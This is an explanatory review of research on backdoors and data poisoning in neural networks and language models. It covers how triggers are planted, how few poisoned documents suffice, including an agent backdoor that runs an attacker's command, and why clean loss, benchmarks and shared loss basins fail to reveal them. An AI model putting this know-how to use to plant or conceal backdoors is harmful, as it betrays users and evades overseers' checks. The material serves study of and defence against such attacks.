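# Backdoors and rare-trigger behaviours under weight interpolation and model merging

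## Backdoors, low-loss paths and merged models

A backdoor in a neural network is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs, the network works as its user expects. The simplest examples are in image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Before training, they added a small pattern to the bottom right corner of a tenth of the training pictures and changed their labels to one chosen class. Both networks then assigned nearly every picture with the pattern to that class, and classified ordinary pictures almost as well as a network without a backdoor.

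The corner pattern is the trigger. In other systems, the trigger can be a word, a phrase or some other condition that the input meets. Inputs with the trigger are called triggered, and those without it are called clean. For image patches, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, write the triggered version of a clean image x as m ⊙ δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x. Here δ contains the pattern, m is a mask equal to one where the pattern goes and zero elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces one part of the image with the pattern and leaves the rest unchanged.

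A backdoored model is evaluated on clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs it answers correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) judge defences by how well they lower ASR while keeping clean accuracy high. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers of Zhao and colleagues had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%, against 88% for an untampered network, and ASRs of 99.93% and 98%.

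An attacker can put a backdoor into a network just by slipping mislabelled examples into its training data. An attacker who controls the training can also change the procedure itself or set some of the weights by hand. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if it does well on held-out examples, which contain no triggers. In a classifier of handwritten digits whose trigger was one bright pixel in the corner, error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a network without a backdoor. The classifier failed to give triggered images the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation on clean data cannot by itself detect the attack.

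The same experiments give some idea of where a backdoor sits in a network. An attacker could in principle add a separate trigger detector, but the user usually fixes the architecture, so the detector has to share the existing weights with the ordinary task. In the digit classifier, Gu and colleagues saw first-layer filters that seemed only to recognise the trigger. In a classifier of American traffic signs, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Part of this backdoor survived when they kept the earlier layers and retrained the final ones on clean Swedish signs. The new classifier got 74.9% of clean images right and 61.6% of triggered ones, while a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, lost only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared.

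### Weight space, barriers and basins

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Listed in a fixed order, they are the coordinates of a point w in weight space, which has one dimension per weight and so often has millions of dimensions. Every other point in this space is also a network with the same architecture, though most of these networks are useless. A loss function measures how wrong a network's outputs are. Its average over a dataset D, written L_D(w), can be treated as the height of a landscape above w, and training moves w downhill on this landscape.

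Given two networks with weights w1 and w2, linear interpolation takes the models

(1 − t)·w1 + t·w2, for t from 0 to 1,

which lie on the straight line between them. At t = ½ every weight is the mean of the two originals. Nothing guarantees that a network on this line works, even if both ends do. The usual measure of how badly it fails is the loss barrier, the rise of loss along the path above the level expected from the endpoints. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines it for a straight line between networks of similar loss as

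max over t of L_D((1 − t)·w1 + t·w2) − ½·(L_D(w1) + L_D(w2)).

A loss basin is a region of weight space where a straight line between any two models crosses no loss barrier. In practice, researchers tolerate a small rise along the line. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured classification error instead of loss at 30 evenly spaced points on each line, and did not count a rise of less than two percentage points as a barrier.

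The subscript D matters because heights, barriers and basins depend on the dataset as well as the networks. Frankle and colleagues found a small difference between datasets. Past a certain point in training, copies of the image network Inception-v3 had no barrier between them on test images, but a barrier remained on the training images at every starting point they tried. Zhao and colleagues report a larger difference. They joined an ordinary classifier to one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. Along the path they found, there was a barrier in the loss on altered images but not on normal ones. A path can therefore be called low-loss only for particular data. If those data are all clean, the measurement does not cover how models on the path respond to triggered inputs.

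### Curves between independently trained networks

Networks on the straight line between the weights of two independently trained networks usually have very high error. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reports a test error of 90% in the middle of the line between two copies of VGG-16, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this is no better than guessing. For two residual architectures, whose layers have shortcut connections around them, the worst errors along the line were 80% and 66%. Results like these had supported the view that the loss landscape consists of separate valleys, each with its own solution at the bottom.

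In 2018 two groups showed independently that curved paths can go around the high ground. Garipov and colleagues used, among other shapes, the quadratic Bézier curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w1 + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w2, for t from 0 to 1.

The curve starts at w1 and ends at w2. The point θ, which is also a full set of weights, bends the curve towards itself, but the curve does not usually pass through it. At t = ½, for example, the model is ¼·w1 + ½·θ + ¼·w2. Training keeps the endpoints fixed and adjusts only θ, to minimise the expected loss of φ(t) when t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each step draws one value of t, computes the weights φ(t), runs that network on training examples, and moves θ in the direction that lowers the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ is 2t(1 − t) times the gradient at φ(t), so θ moves most when t is near ½ and not at all when t is 0 or 1.

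Sampling t uniformly is not the same as sampling uniformly by distance along the curve. Averaging over distance would need a gradient that is intractable for Bézier curves, so Garipov and colleagues used uniform t and checked afterwards that the two averages were very close. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished curves. A path of two straight segments with a bend between them also worked. Different random seeds gave different paths of this kind between the same endpoints. For two VGG-16 endpoints 50 units apart, the bends of two such paths were 29.6 units apart.

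The other group, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, borrowed a method from molecular physics in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). They placed a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line and adjusted each one to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain. They added more networks where the loss between neighbours was still high. In the deep architectures they tried, test error along the resulting paths rose by at most about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points on the harder CIFAR-100. Barriers were larger in shallow and narrow networks.

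Networks on a low-loss path can behave differently even when their loss is equal. For the deep architectures that Draxler and colleagues tested, the sets of misclassified test images at any two endpoints overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of one endpoint with those of a second model further along the curve. When the second model came from about t = 0.4 or later, the pair did as well as the two independently trained endpoints combined, which would be very unlikely if the second model merely repeated the first one's answers. Later work tries to use this possibility of different behaviour at the same loss to repair a backdoored network, by training a curve on clean data.

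### When a straight line is enough

Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two networks must share to avoid an error barrier, which is a rise in error along the straight line between their weights. They trained one network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of examples and random image distortions. When the copies shared only their initial random weights, error on the line rose to the level of guessing for every network except a small digit classifier. The barrier disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16, both on CIFAR-10, and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the effect by itself. To test this on the two CIFAR-10 networks, the group gave the copies a full-length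 training run after the split, and the barriers were the same.

Two networks that learned the same task from different starting points are hard to average, largely because the neurons inside a layer have no natural order. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs the sum of the two. With weights (1, −1), the first neuron passes on positive inputs, the second passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped, and the network computes |x|. Swapping the neurons changes the weights to (−1, 1), which is a different point in weight space, but the network still computes |x|. At a fraction t of the way from the first point to the second, the network computes |1 − 2t|·|x|. Its output therefore shrinks to zero for every input at the midpoint, where the weights are (0, 0), and then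 grows back to |x|.

This is permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons of a layer, and reordering the connections into the next layer to match, changes the weights but not the function. (In the example both outgoing connections have weight 1, so swapping them makes no difference.) A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, and the counts for successive layers multiply, as Crisostomi shows. For a single layer of 512 neurons the count has more than 1,100 digits, so two independent training runs have practically no chance of settling on the same ordering. A reordered copy of a backdoored network responds to every input, including triggered ones, exactly as the original does, however far apart the two are in weight space.

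The symmetry is also one possible explanation for why loss can stay low along a curve between two networks when it rises along a straight line. Draxler and colleagues considered a two-neuron network that computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Every path from this network to the same network with its neurons swapped passes through weights that get at least one case wrong. With a spare third neuron, the swap can happen in stages. The spare takes over one neuron's role while that neuron changes to its new role, and the network gets every case right throughout. Wide and deep networks have plenty of this spare capacity.

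If neuron ordering is the main obstacle, then reordering one network's neurons to match the other's should flatten the loss along the line between them. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most trained solutions would fall into a single basin after suitable reordering, but later experiments support a weaker claim. The algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) joined large residual networks by straight lines with no barrier but failed to do so for thin ones, and the paper describes permutation as a necessary but incomplete part of the explanation. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), reordering cut the error barrier between two differently initialised networks from around 70% to between 3% and 8%.

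### Weight averaging and task vectors

Model merging combines several networks of the same architecture into one by arithmetic on their weights, with little or no further training. Weight averaging, the simplest form, takes the mean of each weight across the networks. Most merging today starts from a pretrained model, which is a large network trained on broad data, and fine-tuned versions of it, each trained further, but more briefly, for a particular task. Merging can run on consumer hardware, and people who merge public models often have no access to the data used to train them. According to Crisostomi, merged models make up roughly 30% of those on the Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of language models run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

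If w_pre stands for the pretrained weights and w_i for the weights of the i-th fine-tuned model, the difference τ_i = w_i − w_pre is that model's task vector. It records what fine-tuning changed. As Zhang and colleagues set out, the common merging methods can all take the form

w_merged = w_pre + λ_1·τ_1 + … + λ_N·τ_N,

and differ mainly in how they choose the merging coefficients λ_i and in whether they edit the task vectors first. With every λ_i equal to 1/N the pretrained weights cancel and the result is the plain average of the N models. Task arithmetic, a widely used alternative for models with different specialities, sets every coefficient to 0.3 however many models there are. Some methods give each layer a coefficient of its own.

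Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can usually be averaged because they do not have the ordering problem. Pretraining sets the order of the neurons, and Crisostomi notes that fine-tuning largely preserves it, so the hundredth neuron of a layer has much the same function in every version. The situation resembles a late split in the experiments of Frankle and colleagues, except that their copies went on to train on the same examples, whereas fine-tuned models often learn different tasks. Changes learned for different tasks can interfere with one another even though the neurons line up, and much research on merging is about reducing that interference.

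The merging coefficient scales everything in a task vector. If fine-tuning put a backdoor in one of five models, a plain average of the five shrinks the weight changes behind that backdoor to a fifth of their original size, but it also shrinks the changes behind the model's useful skill by the same factor. This dilution is why some researchers have proposed averaging as a defence.

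## Why average loss does not register a rare behaviour

Whether averaging, or any other change of weights, has weakened a backdoor is a question about triggered inputs. The average loss on a dataset is a poor guide to it, because each kind of input counts towards the average only in proportion to its share of the data. If a share p of the inputs carry the trigger, the average loss is

L = (1 − p)·L_clean + p·L_triggered,

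where L_clean is the average loss on the clean inputs and L_triggered the average loss on the triggered ones. Suppose L stays at or below a ceiling c everywhere along a path. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is never negative, so the triggered part of the sum cannot exceed the whole. This gives

L_triggered ≤ c/p,

and the triggered loss reaches c/p if the clean loss is zero.

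Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the labelled answer, so a loss of c = 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95%. If the average loss is c and a fraction p of the data is triggered, the loss on the triggered data can be at most c/p. When p = 0.1, this limit is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61%. When p = 10⁻⁵, the limit is 5,000, which has no practical effect because a model that gives the labelled answer one chance in a million has a loss of only 13.8. When p = 0, the triggered term drops out of the average and the triggered loss has no limit.

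The same arithmetic applies to changes along a path. Suppose a fraction p = 10⁻⁴ of inputs contain the trigger, and the loss on those inputs rises from 0.01 to 9.21 between one model and the next. The probability of the labelled answer on triggered inputs falls from 99% to 0.01%, but the average loss rises by only 10⁻⁴ × 9.20, or about 0.0009, so a plot of the loss along this path would look flat. Classification error is even less sensitive because it cannot exceed 100%, so a complete reversal on the triggered inputs changes the average error by at most p. Under the two-point tolerance that Frankle and colleagues used, a behaviour confined to 1% of the test inputs could appear or vanish completely without counting as a barrier.

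The average loss can stay flat whether the backdoor works or has gone, whichever labels the triggered inputs carry. A high loss on those inputs means that the backdoor works if the labels are correct, and that it has gone if the labels are the attacker's.

### Rare in training, in testing or in use

The value of p in the formula depends on the dataset being measured. It can differ between the training data, the test data and the inputs a model receives in use, because a trigger can be common in one of them and absent from another.

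In the image experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the trigger was common in training. It appeared in 10% of the images, and in 30% for one of the networks in a further experiment. At 10%, a network that ignored the trigger would contradict the labels of about 9% of the training set, since the other 1% or so already belonged to the attacker's class. Training loss therefore registers this backdoor, because it stays high until the network fits those labels. The ordinary test images don't carry the trigger, so p = 0 and the test loss is the same whatever the network does with triggered images. To measure ASR, researchers need another test set in which every image carries the trigger.

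How often a trigger appears in use depends on what it is and who supplies the inputs. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a particular year in the system date, so the trigger goes from appearing in no requests to appearing in all of them when that year begins.

Their experiments also suggest that training loss can fail to register a backdoor even when the poisoned share is large. They fine-tuned a language model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean conversations. For one combination, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with training losses within 0.007 of each other, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Given the numbers they tried, poisoned conversations must have made up at least 19% of the training set in those runs. A likely reason is that a language model's loss is an average over tokens,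 the word fragments it reads and writes. Each poisoned conversation was a copy of a clean one with a different year and one extra command, so most of its tokens were equally easy to predict with or without the backdoor. The relevant p is therefore the share of tokens whose prediction depends on the trigger, which is much smaller than the share of conversations that are poisoned.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

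Earlier work on poisoning the pretraining of language models assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the larger models saw proportionally more clean data. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount of text. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds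 for each of the 24 combinations.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. They had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for text that looks random. When perplexity rose by 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

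The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. According to charts in Anthropic's account of the study, the smallest model acquired the backdoor later than the others with 250 documents, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. The results were more similar across model sizes with 500 documents.

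At these rates, even training loss barely changes. For the 13-billion-parameter model, p is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so a change of 10 in the loss on every poisoned token would change the average over the training set by 0.000016.

A model can learn a backdoor at such a small p because each training step uses a small batch of examples, not the average over the whole training set. When a batch contains a poisoned document, that document contributes to the step, and adding clean documents elsewhere in the training set does not shrink its contribution. The clean documents also contain no trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the response directly. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset any dilution.

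Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the output of Pythia, an openly published language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and again found that the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of these examples when they were packed densely into a few batches. The team hypothesises that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and dense packing gives fewer steps for the same number of examples.

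Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch language in the same way, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to these results, the required number of poisoned examples grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, though they caution that many other formulas would fit.

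#### How constant the number is

Other fine-tuning studies have found similar thresholds, but at different numbers of poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold near 50 for Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a date-triggered backdoor, and no run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached an ASR of 90%. Success became common only from about 1,000. The required number seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the training method, even where it barely depends on the amount of clean data.

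More complex behaviour may also need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a command-line agent run an attacker's command. When they poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens, and used the more effective of their two triggers, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. When they poisoned 0.0005%, the success rate was far lower but above zero, even though that is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount that was enough for gibberish.

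The rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters has at least one clear exception. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Phantom Transfer* (2026), where the poisoned data pushed a model towards mentioning a chosen subject, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 among 10,000, the same proportion of 40%.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier labelled 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%. They suggest that because the low digits and the patch always occurred together in the first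 training set, the network could attribute the label 7 to either. The added images rule out the digits, leaving the patch. In a language-model experiment with a fixed set of 5,000 poisoned examples, adding 100,000 clean ones raised the triggered behaviour from 0% to 72% of responses, while the poisoned share of the data fell from 100% to under 5%. A small p in training therefore does not show that a backdoor is weak.

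### Clean loss neither reveals a backdoor nor preserves it

If the trigger never appears in the test data (p = 0), two networks can have identical test loss and respond to the trigger in opposite ways. Poisoned language models also score about the same as clean ones on ordinary evaluations. Souly and colleagues ran a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's on every one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model. On shell tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

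Poison might still show up in the clean loss by pulling the weights away from where clean data alone would have put them. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) write the training loss as the same kind of mixture, (1 − ε)·clean + ε·poison, where ε is the poisoned share. For a smooth loss with a single well-defined minimum nearby, they prove that the trained weights move by a distance proportional to ε, while the clean loss rises only in proportion to ε². A tenth of the poison therefore causes a hundredth of the rise in clean loss. This happens because the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, so close to the minimum it rises with the square of the distance.

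Real networks follow this law only loosely. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on poisoned text, the damage to clean performance grew as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Their poison also had no trigger. It was meant to degrade the model in general, and they used higher poisoning rates than backdoor attacks do. The proof shows why clean loss can be insensitive to small amounts of poison, but it does not predict how large the effect of a particular backdoor will be.

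When p = 0 in the training data, L equals L_clean and its gradient contains no term for triggered inputs. The objective therefore does not directly favour keeping or removing the backdoor, and weight changes that leave clean loss unchanged can alter it. Path repair, which trains a curve between backdoored models on clean data, depends on this. Clean training removes the backdoor only as a side effect.

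This side effect varies a good deal in strength. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then finished the run on clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. In another experiment, three models that began with an ASR near 100% lost it at different speeds, depending on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. Clean training also made the backdoor more selective for a time. Phrases that resembled the trigger had sometimes activated the backdoor, but they quickly stopped doing so, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. In fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought ASR close to zero.

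Clean examples weaken a backdoor much faster if they relate to what it does. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger. Fine-tuning it on about 100 German questions with English answers was then enough to cut the attack success rate to below 30%. Someone who does not know what the backdoor does would have no particular reason to choose such examples.

### Robustness loss along a flat path

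Loss can also stay flat along a path while behaviour varies on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Zhao and colleagues built paths between two ordinary classifiers, between two trained to resist such images, and between one of each kind. All were VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained each path on ordinary images with ordinary loss. They then attacked nine evenly spaced models on each path, altering the images in ten steps to raise the model's loss while changing each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range in total. The robustness loss is the loss on the altered images, measured against their true labels.

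Ordinary loss showed no barrier on any of the three paths, but robustness loss showed one on all of them. This barrier was more pronounced on the two paths with a resistant network at one or both ends. The barrier between two resistant networks matters most here because a difference between the endpoints cannot explain it. Both endpoints resist the attack and ordinary loss stays low along the path, but the models between them are less resistant than either.

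Unlike a backdoor trigger, which is one fixed pattern, the attack computes a new alteration for every image and every model on the path. Robustness loss is therefore close to a worst case around each image, while L_triggered is an average over a fixed set of inputs. In both cases, ordinary data contain practically none of the altered inputs, so p is effectively zero and ordinary loss does not constrain how the models handle them.

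Zhao and colleagues link the barrier in robustness loss to curvature. Two models can have the same loss on an image but differ in how steeply that loss climbs as the pixels change. Along the paths, robustness loss correlated strongly with the sharpest curvature of the loss around the images. Their mathematical argument for the link is less convincing than the measurement. They assume that each image's loss is constant along the path and differentiate this equality with respect to the pixels. That step is valid only if the loss is also constant along the path for all nearby images, but then the curvature would be constant too and there would be no barrier.

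Training a path on adversarially altered images instead of ordinary ones removed the robustness barrier between two ordinary networks and between two resistant ones, but not between an ordinary network and a resistant one.

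## Whether models in the same loss basin share rare behaviours

Clean data cannot directly show how a model responds to a trigger, but it may seem possible to infer the response from where the model lies in weight space. Suppose a user has one model that they trust and another from an unknown source, and finds no loss barrier on the straight line between them. They might then reason as follows:

1. A straight line of low loss joins the two models.
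2. Models joined in this way compute similar functions on the data.
3. Models that compute similar functions on the data also behave similarly on rare inputs.

The two models would then share their rare behaviours, and if the trusted one has no backdoor, the other has none either.

Anyone with both sets of weights can measure whether the first premise holds. The user in this example has no triggered inputs, so here the premise means low loss on clean data.

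The second premise is roughly true. When a classifier's top choice is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A classifier with an average loss of 0.05 can therefore be wrong on at most 0.05/0.69, or about 7%, of the inputs, and two such classifiers can disagree on at most about 14%. But this limit depends only on the two models' own losses, so it holds equally when there is a loss barrier between them.

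*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every model on the straight line between two networks' weights has zero loss on a dataset, then each example in the dataset activates the same neurons in both networks. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron replaces negative values with zero and all neurons count equally towards the output. As the weights move along the line at a steady rate, any neuron that switches on or off for an example bends the output upward. These bends cannot cancel because they are all upward, but zero loss requires the output to stay constant, so no neuron can switch. The proof does not cover inputs outside the dataset, where the two networks may activate different neurons and produce different outputs.

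### A clean and a backdoored model in one basin

The third premise is the one that fails, and a simple case shows how. Let a classifier's score for the attacker's label be

g(x) + v·s(x),

where g(x) is the ordinary score and s(x) is a trigger detector, equal to 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. With v = 0 the classifier has no backdoor. With v = 10, suppose the extra term is large enough to make the attacker's label win. If the two classifiers have the same weights everywhere else, the model at a fraction t of the way between them gives the score g(x) + 10t·s(x). On clean inputs s(x) is zero, so every model on the line gives exactly the same output and the loss is perfectly flat. On triggered inputs, the extra term grows from 0 to 10 along the same line.

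Real backdoors are less neatly separated from the rest of the network, but clean and backdoored models can still be this close on clean data. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They trained one model on clean data and five on data in which a fifth of the examples were poisoned, each with a different kind of trigger. When they averaged the clean model with each backdoored one, clean accuracy was between 92.7% and 93.1%, always slightly higher than that of the backdoored model alone.

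The models at the two ends behaved very differently on triggered inputs. With an inserted sentence as the trigger, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label 100% of the time and the clean model 3.8%. The smallest gap was 81.5% against 41.4%, for a trigger made of words that already tend to go with the attacker's label. Arora and colleagues measured accuracy only at the midpoint, so their results do not rule out a small barrier elsewhere on the line. But they found no sign of a barrier at the midpoint, where one would normally expect it to be highest.

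A user who applied the three-step argument to one of these pairs would conclude that the backdoored model was safe.

### The same backdoor on both sides of a barrier

Models separated by a loss barrier can also behave identically. For example, the two-neuron network for |x| computes the same function when its neurons are swapped, but a barrier separates the original weights from the swapped ones.

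Peng and colleagues deliberately make such a copy of a backdoored network. They go layer by layer, looking for the order of neurons that makes the layer's outputs differ most, position by position, from the original's on a set of clean examples. The copy has the same clean accuracy and attack success rate as the original but, according to Peng and colleagues, lies in a different loss basin. They use the two networks as endpoints for a repair method.

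A broader definition would avoid this counterexample by counting two models as sharing a basin if some reordering of one model's neurons removes the barrier between them. A permuted copy would then always share a basin with its original, since undoing the permutation restores the original weights. But finding the best reordering exactly is intractable for large networks. Lubana and colleagues match neurons greedily, one layer at a time, as *Git Re-Basin* did. This kind of search can miss a suitable reordering even when one exists.

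Even the broader definition may not put all models with the same backdoor in one basin. Two networks trained separately on the same poisoned data could both learn the backdoor, but independently trained networks normally have a barrier between them, and reordering has often reduced that barrier without removing it. The third premise also still fails under the broader definition, because the clean and backdoored BERT models can be averaged without reordering.

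### Barriers that track what a model relies on

In some experiments, loss barriers have nevertheless separated models that rely on different input features. Lubana and colleagues produced such differences by adding a shortcut to the CIFAR-10 images, a small box whose position indicates the class. Image classifiers learn to use the box more readily than they learn to recognise the picture.

Lubana and colleagues define a model's mechanism by which changes to an input leave its loss the same. A classifier that relies on the picture does equally well wherever the box is, while one that relies on the box does badly when the box moves. They tested each network on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the correct box but a picture from another class.

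They first compared networks trained on images with boxes to networks trained on images without them. They found no straight line of low loss between the two kinds, even after reordering neurons. They found low-loss curves by training a bend point, as Garipov and colleagues had, but a curve that kept loss low on one version of the images did not keep it low on all the others.

They then took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without boxes, which resembles trying to remove a backdoor with clean data. With a small or medium learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the fine-tuned network still relied on the box, and a straight line of low loss on images with boxes connected it to the original. With a large learning rate, the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the box, and a loss barrier appeared between it and the original.

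The one exception to the effect of the learning rate was when every image in the original training set had a box. Fine-tuning then produced a barrier and a new mechanism even at a small learning rate. The original network had learned to ignore everything in the picture except the box, so it had nothing to use on images without boxes and had to change.

Networks could still rely very heavily on the box after clean fine-tuning. In one test, Lubana and colleagues trained a network on 47,500 images, 60% of them with boxes, and fine-tuned it at a small learning rate on 2,500 images without boxes. It then classified 75.8% of new images without boxes correctly. When the box indicated one class and the picture showed another, it predicted the box's class 90.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on so few images at a large learning rate removed the reliance, but often reduced accuracy substantially.

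They also tested whether forcing a barrier would change the mechanism. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, adds two terms to the loss. One raises the loss, up to a set limit, near the middle of the line between the fine-tuned and original networks. The other makes the network's internal representations of images with and without boxes more similar. In the same test, the fine-tuned network classified images by the box rather than the picture only 8.75% of the time, which is about chance for ten classes. Its accuracy on images without boxes was 74.1%.

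The importance of the barrier term depended on the dataset. In a version of CIFAR-100 where the box's colour and position together indicated the class, and 70% of training images had a box, the network followed the box 21.2% of the time with both terms and 88.9% without the barrier term. On CIFAR-10 with the same share of boxes, the figures were 8.6% and 18.6%, so the other term removed most of the reliance on the box by itself. The barrier term alone gave 8.3% there. Both terms require images that contain the cue, which a user who does not know the trigger does not have.

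From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight line of low loss joins two models under any reordering of neurons, the models must have different mechanisms. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. The three-step argument depends on the converse, that models joined by such a line have the same mechanism, which Lubana and colleagues explicitly do not claim. They give linear models as a counterexample. If each input consists of two numbers, a and b, that are equal throughout the dataset, a model that outputs a and a model that outputs b agree on all the data, as does every weighted average of the two. But the two models disagree on any input where a and b differ.

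#### Differences that training produced by chance

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) planted no cue in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, but still found barriers between models with different strategies. They compared 100 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer.

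For each pair of models, Juneja and colleagues measured loss on 512 ordinary examples at intervals of one tenth along the straight line between the models' weights. They recorded the highest barrier on any stretch of that line and used these heights to sort the models into two clusters. Barriers were generally low within a cluster and higher between clusters. Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model therefore do not always share a basin, even when they learn the same task. Reordering neurons did not seem likely to remove the barriers, because a search for better matches between the models' neurons left their order unchanged.

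The two clusters had average accuracies of 84.4% and 83.9% on ordinary examples. They differed much more on sentence pairs that use the same words but do not follow from each other, such as "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". The larger cluster averaged 30.1% accuracy on these pairs and the smaller one 9.6%. Other tests suggested that the 12 models in the smaller cluster mostly compared the words in the two sentences, while models in the larger cluster took more account of grammar.

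This supports the three-step argument better than the box experiments do, because barriers on ordinary examples predicted behaviour on unusual ones. But the prediction was loose. Models in the larger cluster shared a basin, yet their accuracy on the misleading pairs varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Loss on these pairs also changed along lines with no real barrier on ordinary examples. Between two models that relied on word overlap, the loss was clearly lower in the middle than at the ends, though accuracy did not always improve with it.

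The pattern also varied with the task and the pretrained model. Juneja and colleagues again found two clusters among 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions, but the clusters differed more clearly in their ordinary scores than in their scores on questions with shuffled words. Among 48 models trained to judge grammar, all the substantial barriers involved one model, which did better than the rest on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, gave no clear clusters on MNLI. The distance between two models' weights also predicted their strategies well, so it is hard to say how much the barriers add to the prediction.

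### Which differences a barrier can detect

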